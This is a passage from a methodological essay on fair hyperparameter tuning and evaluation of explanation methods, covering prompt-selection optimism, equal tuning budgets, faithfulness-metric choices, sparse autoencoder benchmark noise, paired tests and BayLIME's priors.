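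Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the problem for language models with tuned prompts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, eleven models, two search methods and four budgets. Their correction, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that the search never used, and splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, one half is used to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the prompts. The final score is the average over the ten splits.

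With random search, the winner's own score was higher than a reference value for this procedure by 3.1 points for maths and 1.9 for law. With the other search method, the differences were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Part of each difference is the real advantage of using the best prompt, not just luck, because the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. SIREN spreads its weights smoothly over the shortlist, and in the main experiments a prompt with an accuracy of 0.35 gets only about 5 percent more weight than one with 0.30. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can mix error with a difference between reporting rules.

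Their tables allow a cleaner estimate of this optimism because they include a simpler rule, which picks one winner on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score in all four combinations. The true optimism is probably slightly smaller, since part of that gap comes from making a slightly worse choice with only half of the questions. Someone tuning an explanation method with 50 candidate settings could use the same procedure, with explained inputs in place of questions.

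A long search can also make a model worse on test data. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues let a coding agent spend three days improving a model that forecasts forest carbon. The agent blended predictions from a pool of 1,449 candidates and cut the validation error by 37 percent, but the test error was 25 percent higher than the starting model's. The paper attributes this reversal to overfitting by the blend, although its table lists the tested submission as a single model.

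### What "equal" can mean

Giving both methods identical values favours the method those values were chosen for. In Wang and colleagues' study, for instance, one method's default damping constant could severely degrade another method's results. Some settings also exist in only one method, such as LIME's kernel width, which Kernel SHAP lacks. But identical values are right for choices that define the test, such as the model being explained, the inputs and the values that replace deleted pixels.

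Running every method on its defaults favours the new method whenever its developers chose its defaults using the benchmarks in the same paper. Those defaults are already tuned to the benchmarks, while the old method's defaults usually come from other data. Comparing methods on their defaults is fair only if the developers fixed the new method's defaults before they saw the test data.

Giving every method the same number of trials removes the advantage calculated above but favours methods with few settings. Suppose a good result requires each setting to fall in the best fifth of its range. A random trial then succeeds with probability 1/5 if there is one such setting, 1/25 if there are two and 1/125 if there are three. For a 90 percent chance of at least one success, a method needs 11 trials with one setting, 57 with two and 287 with three. Twenty trials each would therefore be enough for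 the method with one setting but far too few for the method with three.

Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, offers a precedent. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, compared several optimisers on nine tasks, using random search with a range of budgets. Tuning additional settings generally became more useful as the budget grew. But even at large budgets, the most reliable option was to tune only the learning rate of Adam, a popular optimiser, and leave its other settings at their recommended values. They also cite concurrent work by Choi and colleagues, who noted that some optimisers contain others as special cases. With perfect tuning, the more general optimiser can never do worse than its special case.

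Extra settings can therefore help or hurt a method, depending on the search budget. With a small budget, the search tries too few of the possible combinations. A large budget makes it possible to use the extra settings to fit the method more closely to the benchmark, and if the method includes its competitor as a special case, tuning can always select that case. A method that adds a prior to its competitor has this advantage if the prior's strength can be tuned down to zero.

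Giving each method the same number of trials also doesn't account for how long each trial takes. In the film-review experiment from *Show Your Work*, training the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a GPU and training logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on a CPU, so ten trials of the network took as long as about 250 of logistic regression. An equal computing budget corrects for this but favours fast methods. Explanation methods differ greatly in running time, since Kernel SHAP usually needs far more runs of the model for each explanation than a gradient method does. Running time also depends on the hardware and on how efficient the code is.

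Lourie and colleagues multiply the number of trials by the average computation per trial, to account for some trials taking longer than others. Tuning the number of training epochs for a language model makes some trials longer, and adjusting for this changed one of their conclusions. They then found weak evidence that it was better to leave the number of epochs at its default.

Another option is to tune each method until its score stops rising. This comes closest to comparing the methods at their best, and it favours methods that have many settings and can reach high scores. But it is hard to tell when a score has stopped rising. A tuning curve always flattens as n approaches the number of trials, because it can't rise above the highest observed score, so a flat end doesn't prove that the search is complete. A confidence band is better evidence, and so is a further batch of trials that brings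 no improvement.

The last option is to let each method's proponents tune it. This guards against neglect, since they want the method to win and know which settings matter. But this option favours methods with a large and active following, and human effort is hard to measure. Dodge and colleagues note that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has narrowed the search ranges of popular methods. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and focus on reporting instead.

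Teja S and colleagues suggest a way to make this expertise explicit. They define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings. The developers should supply both, and the distribution must not depend on the dataset. LIME's developers, for example, would publish a distribution for the kernel width along with the algorithm. A method that works well only in a tiny region of a wide distribution would then do badly at small tuning budgets, as it would for most users. Developers could still cheat by supplying a very narrow distribution around the values that win on the benchmark, so they need to commit to a distribution before the comparison.

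The most defensible way to support a claim that a new idea caused an improvement is to combine several of these options. The researcher fixes each method's search distribution in advance, tunes both methods with random search, and compares their full tuning curves, which plot performance against computation. If one curve is higher throughout, the conclusion doesn't depend on which budget counts as equal, but if the curves cross, the researcher has to state the budget at which the claim holds.

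An unequal comparison is still informative when the method with the smaller tuning budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that more tuning of the winner can't reverse that result. They mention an LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for 1,500 rounds. Comparing it with a new model tuned for fewer rounds supports a conclusion only if the new model wins, because a loss could be due to the smaller budget.

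### Defaults and cost

Some researchers object to tuning baselines because users run the defaults. This is a good reason to report the default score, which shows what users get without any tuning. It doesn't justify comparing a default baseline with a tuned new method, because users would run the new method on its defaults too. A default score also doesn't show which idea is better. If the old method catches up after ten tuning trials, the practical advice may be to change its defaults.

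*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses PUCT, a standard rule for choosing which moves to explore in a game, as a fixed reference during the search for new algorithms and then as a competitor in the final tournaments. As the reference, PUCT kept the untuned default of 2.0 for its exploration constant. For the tournaments, the researchers tuned PUCT along with the other baselines and set the constant to 5.0.

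The other objection is that tuning takes too long. Kernel SHAP needed about 24 hours for 9,000 credit records, but tuning can use far fewer. At the same speed, 200 records take about 32 minutes per setting, and 50 settings take about 27 hours. The researcher then runs the full set once with the chosen values. The smaller sample makes the scores noisier and the chosen values somewhat worse, and the final run on other records will reflect this.

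Equal tuning can also take fewer runs than unequal tuning. Fifty trials of the new method and one of the old make 51 runs, while five of each make ten. The new method's score will probably be lower with five trials, but the gap will better reflect the difference between the methods. A researcher who has the compute for only one run of the old method can compare its score with the new method's curve at n = 1, which is the new method's average score over random settings.

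### Methods that trade accuracy against sparsity

Some methods have no single best score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that uses more features at a time reconstructs the model's activations more accurately, but its output is harder to interpret. If one SAE explains 80 percent of the variance with 20 active features and another explains 85 percent with 60, neither is clearly better, and no amount of tuning will settle it. The useful comparison is between the methods' frontiers. A method's frontier is the best accuracy it reaches at each level of sparsity. One method is better over a range of sparsity levels if its frontier is higher throughout that range.

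Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) make this kind of comparison in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They propose a new SAE, the AEN-SAE, that aims to avoid "dead" features, which never become active. On artificial data with uncorrelated features, most methods had similar frontiers. The AEN-SAE had no dead features and explained slightly less variance. One competitor, adaptive LASSO, had no frontier because it settled near the true number of active features regardless of its settings, so the researchers could compare it only at that level.

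Counting trials is difficult here because a trial can either test a new sparsity level or be another try at the same one. TopK, another SAE, keeps the K strongest features and drops the rest, so each value of K gives one point on its frontier. The AEN-SAE has two penalty strengths and at least seven other settings, including an exponent, a percentile and the timing of a warm-up phase. Suppose TopK gets six runs, one for each of six values of K, while a method with two penalties gets twelve, from four values of the first penalty and three of the second. The second method has twice as many runs, but if the first penalty mostly controls sparsity, it gets about three tries at each of four sparsity levels, while TopK gets one try at each of six. If the methods were equally good, the best of three tries would average 0.85 standard deviations above a single try.

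In a fairer design, the researcher fixes the sparsity levels in advance and gives each method the same computation for tuning its other settings at each level. They then score the chosen points on fresh activations, because each point on the frontier is the best of many runs and its original score is biased upward (the winner's curse). Choosing a sparsity level after seeing the curves would add another round of selection.

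Training every method under identical conditions can still handicap a baseline. Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without resampling or substitute gradients, two common ways to revive dead features, though they note that methods like TopK rely heavily on auxiliary losses for this purpose. When features were highly correlated, TopK lost over 95 percent of its dictionary to dead features at typical sparsity levels, while the new AEN-SAE lost about 41 percent. The experiment shows that the AEN-SAE needs such help less, but not how many features TopK would lose when trained as its developers recommend.

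### What researchers do in practice

*Show Your Work*, by Dodge and colleagues, checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. It found that 74 percent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 14 percent described how the search worked, 10 percent gave the number of trials and 8 percent gave the ranges searched. Readers can't tell from the final values alone whether they were the first ones tried or the best of a thousand.

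The missing budgets can be substantial. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the scores in a paper that introduced a test of textual reasoning would take, on average, 2 random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the paper's own model. When they gave every model a large budget, each improved substantially on its published score, and the ranking changed with the budget. For a well-known question-answering model, they needed 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor to match the published figure. They had to choose the search ranges themselves, so these are rough estimates.

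More recent evidence suggests that weak tuning is common but explains only some gains. Zhong and colleagues reproduced the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks and looked up how the original papers had tuned them. Seven papers had run an explicit search, three had tuned on validation data, and ten had used fixed settings. On six benchmarks, they then compared a coding agent that could change anything with the same agent when it could only tune settings. Both versions had 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

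| Benchmark | Original tuning | Average gain, any change allowed | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval | fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD | fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub | explicit search | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench | explicit search | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta | explicit search | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone recovered almost half of the gain on the two benchmarks with fixed settings, but only about a tenth on the three with a documented search. This fits the idea that neglected baselines gain the most from tuning. But tuning still improved two of the searched baselines by more than 4 percent, enough for many papers to claim an advance, so a baseline with a documented search may not be fully tuned. Tuning's share of the gain was small on those three benchmarks mostly because the other changes, such as a different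 detector on Mars-Bench and a new training objective on PFDelta, had large effects.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) gave an agent explicit advice on tuning, which raised its scores on seven of nine machine-learning competitions. The gains came mainly where the agent's original solution was weak, and strong solutions hardly changed. *RSI-Forge* (2026) reports that AI agents beat reproduced baselines in 68 of 120 research tasks. The median normalised baseline score was 0.46 in those tasks and 0.76 in the others, so the agents succeeded mostly where the baseline had more room to improve. Only 5 percent of the successful sessions used tuning alone. Many combined it with other changes, and the paper doesn't establish which change produced the gain.

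These studies all concern predictive models, game-playing programs or agents. They show how large the effect of tuning can be, but not how often it accounts for a published gain in explanation methods. The problem could be worse for explanation methods, because researchers have no correct explanations to check against and so agree less on what a well-tuned baseline looks like.

### What a paper should report

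To judge a comparison, a reader needs the same information about every method in it. For each one, the paper should report which settings were tuned and which were left fixed, the range and scale of each search, the number of trials, the computation per trial and the final values. It should also report the score used to select those values, the data it was computed on, and whether a person, a grid or a random search proposed the settings. The checklist by Dodge and colleagues includes most of these items, along with the code, the data splits and the validation score corresponding to each test score.

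The number of trials should include those run before the official search. A researcher who spends months developing a method has usually tried many versions of it on the same benchmark, but runs the baseline only for the final table. Nobody can reconstruct this effort exactly, but a dated log of experiments, which Sculley and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives a lower bound on the number of trials.

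A tuning curve with a confidence band is more informative than a single best score, and methods with adjustable sparsity need a frontier of score against sparsity. The final scores should come from inputs that were not used to choose the settings. Each baseline's default score should appear next to its tuned score, so readers can see what tuning added. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* does much of this for its 15 external baselines. It tabulates the search range, number of configurations and tuning procedure for each, and froze the chosen values before testing on held-out games.

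A claim that one explanation method outperforms another should include the tuning budget, as in "better than LIME after 50 random trials of each, on images not used for tuning." Another researcher can check this claim, and it leaves open what would happen with 500 trials.

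## Choosing what to tune on when the correct explanation is unknown

Researchers who give every method an equal tuning budget must still choose a selection score, the score used to decide which setting the search keeps. Correct explanations are rarely available, so the easiest option is to tune on a faithfulness metric and then report the same metric.

Tuning on the same metric used for the comparison makes the comparison circular. Suppose a researcher gives two methods 50 trials each, keeps the settings with the best deletion scores, and reports deletion on new images. The method whose settings allow the closest fit to the deletion test will win. It may also give more accurate explanations, but deletion scores can't establish that. Using new images removes the luck involved in picking the best of 50 trials, but a method tuned for deletion will still do well at deletion on any images.

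### A mask optimised for deletion

I-GOS, the method proposed in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), is an extreme case because it optimizes almost the same quantity that the deletion test measures. For each image, it searches for a mask that lowers the class score as much as possible when a reference input replaces the masked pixels. The paper reported that, on two classifiers, I-GOS had better deletion and insertion scores than every heatmap method it was compared with. It also showed a failure case in which the insertion curve stayed flat until almost all the pixels had been restored.

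Two years later, in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the developers acknowledged the more general problem that I-GOS tends to find adversarial masks, which break an important feature without covering all of it. For example, damaging a few pixels around a dog's eyes might stop a classifier from recognising the dog, but the classifier couldn't recognise the dog from those pixels alone. The next version, iGOS++, therefore optimises insertion as well, and it raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 percent on the finer masks. Insertion could reveal the weakness of I-GOS because I-GOS did not optimise it, but iGOS++ does, so insertion is not an independent check on iGOS++.

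*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains a separate network on both deletion and insertion. Both metrics depend on sorting pixels by importance, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers replace the sorted order with a smooth approximation. They argue that other learned explainers imitate older methods or optimise substitute goals, and that optimising attribution quality directly is better. This is convincing if deletion and insertion are what the user wants. But the researchers also group pixels into regions and vary the grid during training to limit pixel-level shortcuts, so even they don't treat every gain on the metrics as a better explanation.

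Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials doesn't remove I-GOS's advantage on deletion. Tuning LIME on deletion adjusts a few hyperparameters for the whole dataset, while I-GOS adjusts a whole mask for every image. If I-GOS wins on deletion, the result supports a claim about deletion scores, but a claim about faithfulness needs other evidence.

Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) found that blurring its heatmaps improved insertion and worsened deletion. It then compared its unblurred maps with other methods on deletion and its blurred maps on insertion, so no single version of the method produced both scores. Grid size involves the same trade-off in *Making Sense of Dependence*, where one size scored 0.402 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, and another scored 0.340 and 0.090.

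### The metrics have settings of their own

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummies on 2,000 ImageNet images. The dummies were a random heatmap, an edge filter and a blob in the middle of the image. The study also varied the reference input for the faithfulness metrics.

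They compared metrics by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The two metrics were pixel flipping (another name for deletion) and Monotonicity Arya, which measures how consistently the class probability rises as pixels are added from least to most important. τ between them was −0.67 with a white reference input and −0.01 with values drawn uniformly from the image's own range.

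Twelve methods form 66 pairs. Ignoring ties, and if higher is better on both metrics, a correlation of −0.67 means the metrics disagree about 55 pairs and agree about 11. (The study seems to orient its scores this way, since it reports a correlation of 0.97 between sparseness and complexity, which would otherwise move in opposite directions.) A method near the top of one ranking is probably near the bottom of the other, and a researcher could change the winner by switching metrics. At −0.01, the metrics agree about roughly half the pairs, so one ranking gives almost no information about the other. Both correlations were computed with the same methods, model and images.

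Changing the reference input can also reorder the methods within one metric. For pixel flipping and Monotonicity Arya, τ between rankings with different reference inputs was sometimes below 0.2, so at least 26 of the 66 pairs of methods changed order. For Selectivity, which removes patches instead of single pixels, τ stayed above 0.85, so at most about five pairs changed. But the random heatmap also ranked well under Selectivity on one classifier, so a metric that ranks methods consistently isn't necessarily valid.

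Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the problem arises even for a linear model. Suppose one input has coefficient 3 and value 0.2, and another has coefficient 1 and value 0.9. Setting each to zero in turn changes the output by 0.6 and 0.9, so the second input matters more. Adding 0.5 to each in turn changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the coefficient times the value, while the effect of adding a given amount of noise depends only on the coefficient. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, RISE and two similar methods get the best possible deletion score with a zero reference, whereas plain gradients and SmoothGrad do so with uniform noise.

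They also tested over 15 methods on real image classifiers. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the reference input, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. But 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They suggest that insertion favours methods that quickly restore a normal-looking image, whatever the reference input.

A metric's other settings include the number of pixels removed per step, the method for turning the curve into one score, and the normalisation of the attributions. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) lists these and shows how a researcher could search accepted settings for the one that most favours a chosen method. The table gives the paper's example on handwritten digits, where lower scores are better. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the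 network layer by layer.

| Method | Score with uniform noise | Score with blur | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 | 1.5 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | 2.5 |

Replacing noise with blur moves LRP from last place to first. As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings instead of one, much as the last column does for two. This makes it harder to choose a convenient setting, but researchers still choose which settings to include. They should fix that list before tuning and use it for every method.

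### Comparing the possible selection scores

The simplest option is to tune on the reported metric with separate images. This fairly compares the methods, but only on which gets the better deletion score after tuning. It also has the circularity described above, so researchers should state the metric and its reference input in their claim.

Tuning on one metric and reporting another can reveal overfitting, as insertion did for I-GOS. But two metrics can share a flaw, such as relying on unnatural images, and if they are unrelated, tuning on one picks an almost arbitrary setting for the other. With a black reference input, Stassin and colleagues found no pair of faithfulness metrics that correlated significantly on all their models and datasets. A researcher can at least run the comparison both ways, first tuning on deletion and reporting insertion, then the reverse. Winning both times is stronger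 evidence for a method than winning only on the metric used to tune it. In a few cases a theoretical rule can replace the metric, as when Wang and colleagues chose a damping constant without retraining.

In synthetic data, the correct answer is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, with correlations and hierarchies like those expected in language models. Researchers train an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions, then check how many it recovered. The benchmark showed that the matching pursuit SAE can improve its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features without learning the true ones, so tuning on reconstruction error would favour it.

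Even here, the researcher must choose what counts as recovery. One score measures how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones, and another measures whether its features fire at the right times. When an SAE uses more features at once, the match in directions tends to hold steady or improve while the firing score usually falls, so tuning on one score leads to different settings than tuning on the other. Real activations also may not be sums of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails when activations are such sums is unlikely to work on a real model. Synthetic data are therefore better for ruling out settings than for making the final choice.

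A researcher can also try to make a real model rely on a known feature, for instance by stamping a small mark on every training photograph of one class. If the classifier relies on the mark, which the researcher has to verify, a good heatmap should highlight it. However, a small mark favours methods that assume compact explanations, and the best settings for finding it may be wrong for features spread over the whole image.

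Human annotation covers natural features but, as with the barley grains, may not match what the model uses. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched SAE features to annotated attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and scored how well the features' activity agreed with the annotations. They then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly.

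For TopK SAEs, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Tuning the dictionary size on the annotations would therefore have picked a dictionary too large according to the test on edited images. A large dictionary is also more likely to produce accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The test on edited images still depends on the annotations, because the annotations determine which features to check.

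Annotated sets can also be unrepresentative. Tětková and colleagues annotated only the barley grains where the answer was obvious to the annotator, 173 for one defect and 145 for the other. Settings tuned on these images might work well for clear, local damage but badly for grains that look unhealthy all over.

### An audit of sparse autoencoder benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether the scores in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, are good enough to guide such choices. He audited six evaluations:

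- Sparse probing trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only k SAE features. It uses 5 datasets.
- The sae-probes version does the same on 113 tasks and chooses the classifier's penalty by cross-validation.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a planted bias. It trains a classifier on data where, for example, profession and gender always coincide, removes the N SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
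- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one profession and checks that recognition of the others survives.
- Autointerp has one language model describe a feature and another predict from the description where the feature will fire.
- RAVEL tests whether SAE features can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing another, such as its language.

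Chanin first ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same public SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2b. Any spread in the scores was therefore noise from the evaluation. The table shows some of the results, where s is the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Score | Mean | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
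| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The minimum reliable difference is the smallest score gap between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that evaluation noise is unlikely to explain. A gap of 0.04 is five times this threshold on sae-probes but less than half of it on SCR with N = 500.

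### Deriving the threshold

Suppose two SAEs have the same true score, and each run adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variance of the difference between their scores is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, the difference would exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, in either direction 5 percent of the time.

But σ has to be estimated by s, from only five runs. The ratio of the difference to s√2 then follows a t-distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. It goes beyond ±2.776 in 5 percent of cases, so the threshold is

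2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose one SAE scores 0.351 on SCR with N = 500 and another scores 0.391. With s = 0.022, the threshold is 3.93s, or 0.086, so the gap of 0.04 could easily be noise. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold, because the factor of √2 in it becomes √(2/S) with S runs each. Three runs give 2.27s, or 0.050, which is still above the gap. Five runs give 1.76s, or 0.039, which is just below it. If the researcher estimates s afresh from those ten runs, there are 8 degrees of freedom and the multiplier falls to 1.46.

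The multipliers Chanin prints, about 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, are smaller than his formula gives. The error would matter here, because a threshold of 1.6s, or 0.035, would make the gap look reliable after three runs.

The thresholds in the table also come from a single SAE. The value of s differed by up to about a factor of two among the four SAEs tested, so a close comparison needs its own estimate of s.

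### Noise from training, and scores that fall as training continues

Retraining an SAE with a new seed also changes its score, and the threshold of 3.93s doesn't include that variation. To measure it, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE (a design with nested dictionaries) that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. He recorded 34 scores at nine points in training and split each score's variance into differences between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run.

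Only 7 of the 34 scores separated the variants, meaning that the choice of variant explained over 20 percent of the variance. In simulations of pure noise, this happened less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic training measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of features still active. The other three were sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and one RAVEL score. For ordinary sparse probing with k = 1, the variant explained 5 percent of the variance and the training seed explained 71 percent.

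On nine of the 34 scores, the best of the four variants was different for each of the three training seeds. A researcher who trains each variant only once could therefore choose a different variant depending on the seed. The count isn't additional evidence that the scores are bad, though. Three random picks from four variants are all different 37.5 percent of the time, so about 13 scores would show this pattern if all 34 were pure noise. Chanin acknowledges that chance could produce the count.

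He also trained four SAEs with larger design differences on 1.5 billion tokens each and tracked their scores during training. TPP fell for all four whenever N was 50 or more, and SCR fell for two even at the usual N of 10. Someone tuning the length of training on these scores would stop too early.

The synthetic data make it unlikely that a falling score reflects real damage from training. On SAEs with known quality, SCR with N = 500 had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the match to the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse. At N = 10, the correlation was 0.65, but an artificial SAE containing exactly the true features still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scoring the correct answer, where one exists, is a useful test of any selection score.

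Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the evaluations. On synthetic data, ordinary sparse probing tracked the true directions fairly well. With k = 16, however, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the score does little to distinguish between good SAEs. Both probing scores also ignore the decoder, the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activations, so a search based on them alone could select a setting that ruins the decoder.

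The training experiments used one language model and at most three seeds, and Chanin also co-developed the synthetic benchmark used as the ground truth. But the main difficulty probably extends beyond these experiments. The scores agreed more on how to rank the four very different SAEs (average rank correlation 0.44) than the four similar variants (0.08). Tuning mostly compares similar variants, so it needs more precise scores than a comparison between very different designs.

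### Splitting inputs, concepts and seeds

A search can overfit to concepts and random seeds as well as to inputs, so the final scores need new concepts, seeds and inputs. With 1,200 images, a researcher might use 200 for tuning and 1,000 for reporting. Photographs of the same object, or passages from the same document, should stay on the same side of the split. Tětková and colleagues divided their grain images 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, and drew the images for evaluating explanations from the test set. In such a design, the validation set is a natural choice for tuning the explanation methods.

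For concept-based methods and SAEs, the concepts also need to be split between tuning and reporting. Settings that work well for recognising professions may not work for languages, and testing on new sentences about the same professions wouldn't reveal this. With the 113 sae-probes tasks, a researcher could tune on 38 and report on the other 75, keeping related tasks in the same set. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so splitting by dataset leaves only one for reporting.

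After choosing a setting, the researcher should retrain and evaluate with seeds that were not used in the search, and report the average over all of them, not the best result. Each of Chanin's Matryoshka runs took about three hours on one graphics processor, so retraining two variants with five new seeds each would take about 30 hours.

### When to use a paired test

When two methods explain the same images, their scores usually rise and fall together, because some images are hard for both. A test that treats the two sets of scores as independent can therefore miss a real difference. A paired test subtracts one method's score from the other's on each image, then checks whether the average difference is significantly different from zero.

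Suppose two methods average 0.74 and 0.70 on the same 100 images. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, and the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.8. Treating the scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 0.20 × √(2/100), or 0.028, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors. But the differences between the two methods' scores on each image have a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.126, which gives a standard error of 0.013. The gap is then 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the first method scores higher on images like these.

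The unit of pairing should match the claim. To claim that one SAE is better than another across concepts, the researcher takes one difference per concept, not one per sentence, because sentences about the same concept are not independent tests. To claim that one way of training SAEs is better, the researcher needs several training runs of each, and using more images doesn't make up for having too few runs. If the two versions share data order and starting weights for each seed, the researcher can pair them by seed. With three seeds, the average difference has to exceed about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant at the 5 percent level, and with five seeds about 1.2 times. If the designs differ so much that runs with the same seed have nothing matched, the researcher should use an unpaired test.

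## How a prior enters an explanation method, and what it can be mistaken for

Equal tuning budgets and fresh test inputs do not show why a new method won. If the method includes a prior, the prior may have supplied true information about the model being explained. It may instead have just made the explanations less variable, as any prior of the same strength would, or given the search one more setting to adjust. BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, is useful for separating these effects because its formula gives the exact share of each explanation that comes from the prior.

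### How BayLIME weighs the prior against the data

In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) keep LIME's procedure but add a prior on the coefficients of its linear model. They assume that the explained model's output for each perturbed copy of the input equals the linear prediction plus random noise with variance 1/α, so a larger α means more precise data. They also assume that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on a value chosen in advance, and these values form the prior mean μ₀. The distribution has variance 1/λ, so a larger λ means a stronger prior.

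The most probable coefficients β are those that minimise

α · Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ · ‖β − μ₀‖²

where xᵢ lists the features of copy i, yᵢ is the model's output for it, and wᵢ is larger for copies closer to the original input. Setting the derivative to zero gives the posterior mean, which BayLIME reports as the explanation:

μₙ = (λI + αXᵀWX)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αXᵀWX β̂)

Here X contains all the copies, W has their weights on its diagonal, and β̂ is the weighted least-squares estimate, which uses no prior. The result is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data estimate. The weights are easiest to read with a single feature, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and n copies that all have the same weight w:

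μₙ = λ/(λ + αwn) · μ₀ + αwn/(λ + αwn) · β̂

Only the ratio λ/α matters for the average. The prior acts like λ/α extra copies of full weight that all agree exactly with μ₀. Zhao and colleagues tried ratios of 20 and 200. With λ/α = 200, n = 100 and w = 1, the prior gets 200/300, or 2/3, of the weight and the data gets 1/3.

Rerunning LIME with a new random seed changes β̂ but not μ₀. If β̂ has a standard deviation of 0.06 across runs, the reported coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02. It falls to a third for any value of μ₀, because the formula doesn't depend on whether μ₀ matches the model. With a ratio of 20, the prior's weight is only 1/6, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The prior has more weight for images because each patch is missing from about half the copies, which makes the sum of x² about n/2 instead of n. A ratio of 200 then gives the prior a weight of 0.8.

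BayLIME has three versions. The uninformative one sets μ₀ to zero and estimates λ and α from the copies. The partially informative one takes μ₀ and λ from outside and estimates α, so the prior's weight can differ a little between runs. In the fully informative version the experimenter supplies all three.

### Ridge regression is a prior centred on zero

If μ₀ is zero, dividing the expression above by α gives LIME's squared error plus (λ/α)·‖β‖², which is ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α. Ordinary LIME with a ridge penalty of 1 therefore has a prior too, which assumes that every coefficient is near zero and counts as much as one full-weight copy. With wn = 100, this prior has a weight of 1/101, or about 1 percent. Comparing BayLIME with LIME means comparing two priors, and LIME's is weak and rarely mentioned.

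In a study of training-data attribution by Wang and colleagues, raising the damping constant tripled one method's score. The constant works like a ridge penalty and contains no information about any training example. Shrinkage can therefore bring a large and real improvement, but that improvement isn't evidence that someone's prior knowledge was correct.

### Consistent and wrong

Researchers often measure consistency by ranking the features in each run and checking how closely the rankings agree. Kendall's W, which Zhao and colleagues use, is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. A fixed, non-zero prior mean raises this score even when the prior mean is wrong.

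In the invented loan model, income has a true effect of 0.30 and savings has a true effect of 0.25. Suppose the least-squares estimates are correct on average and vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.06. The table compares four priors, the last three with a weight of 2/3.

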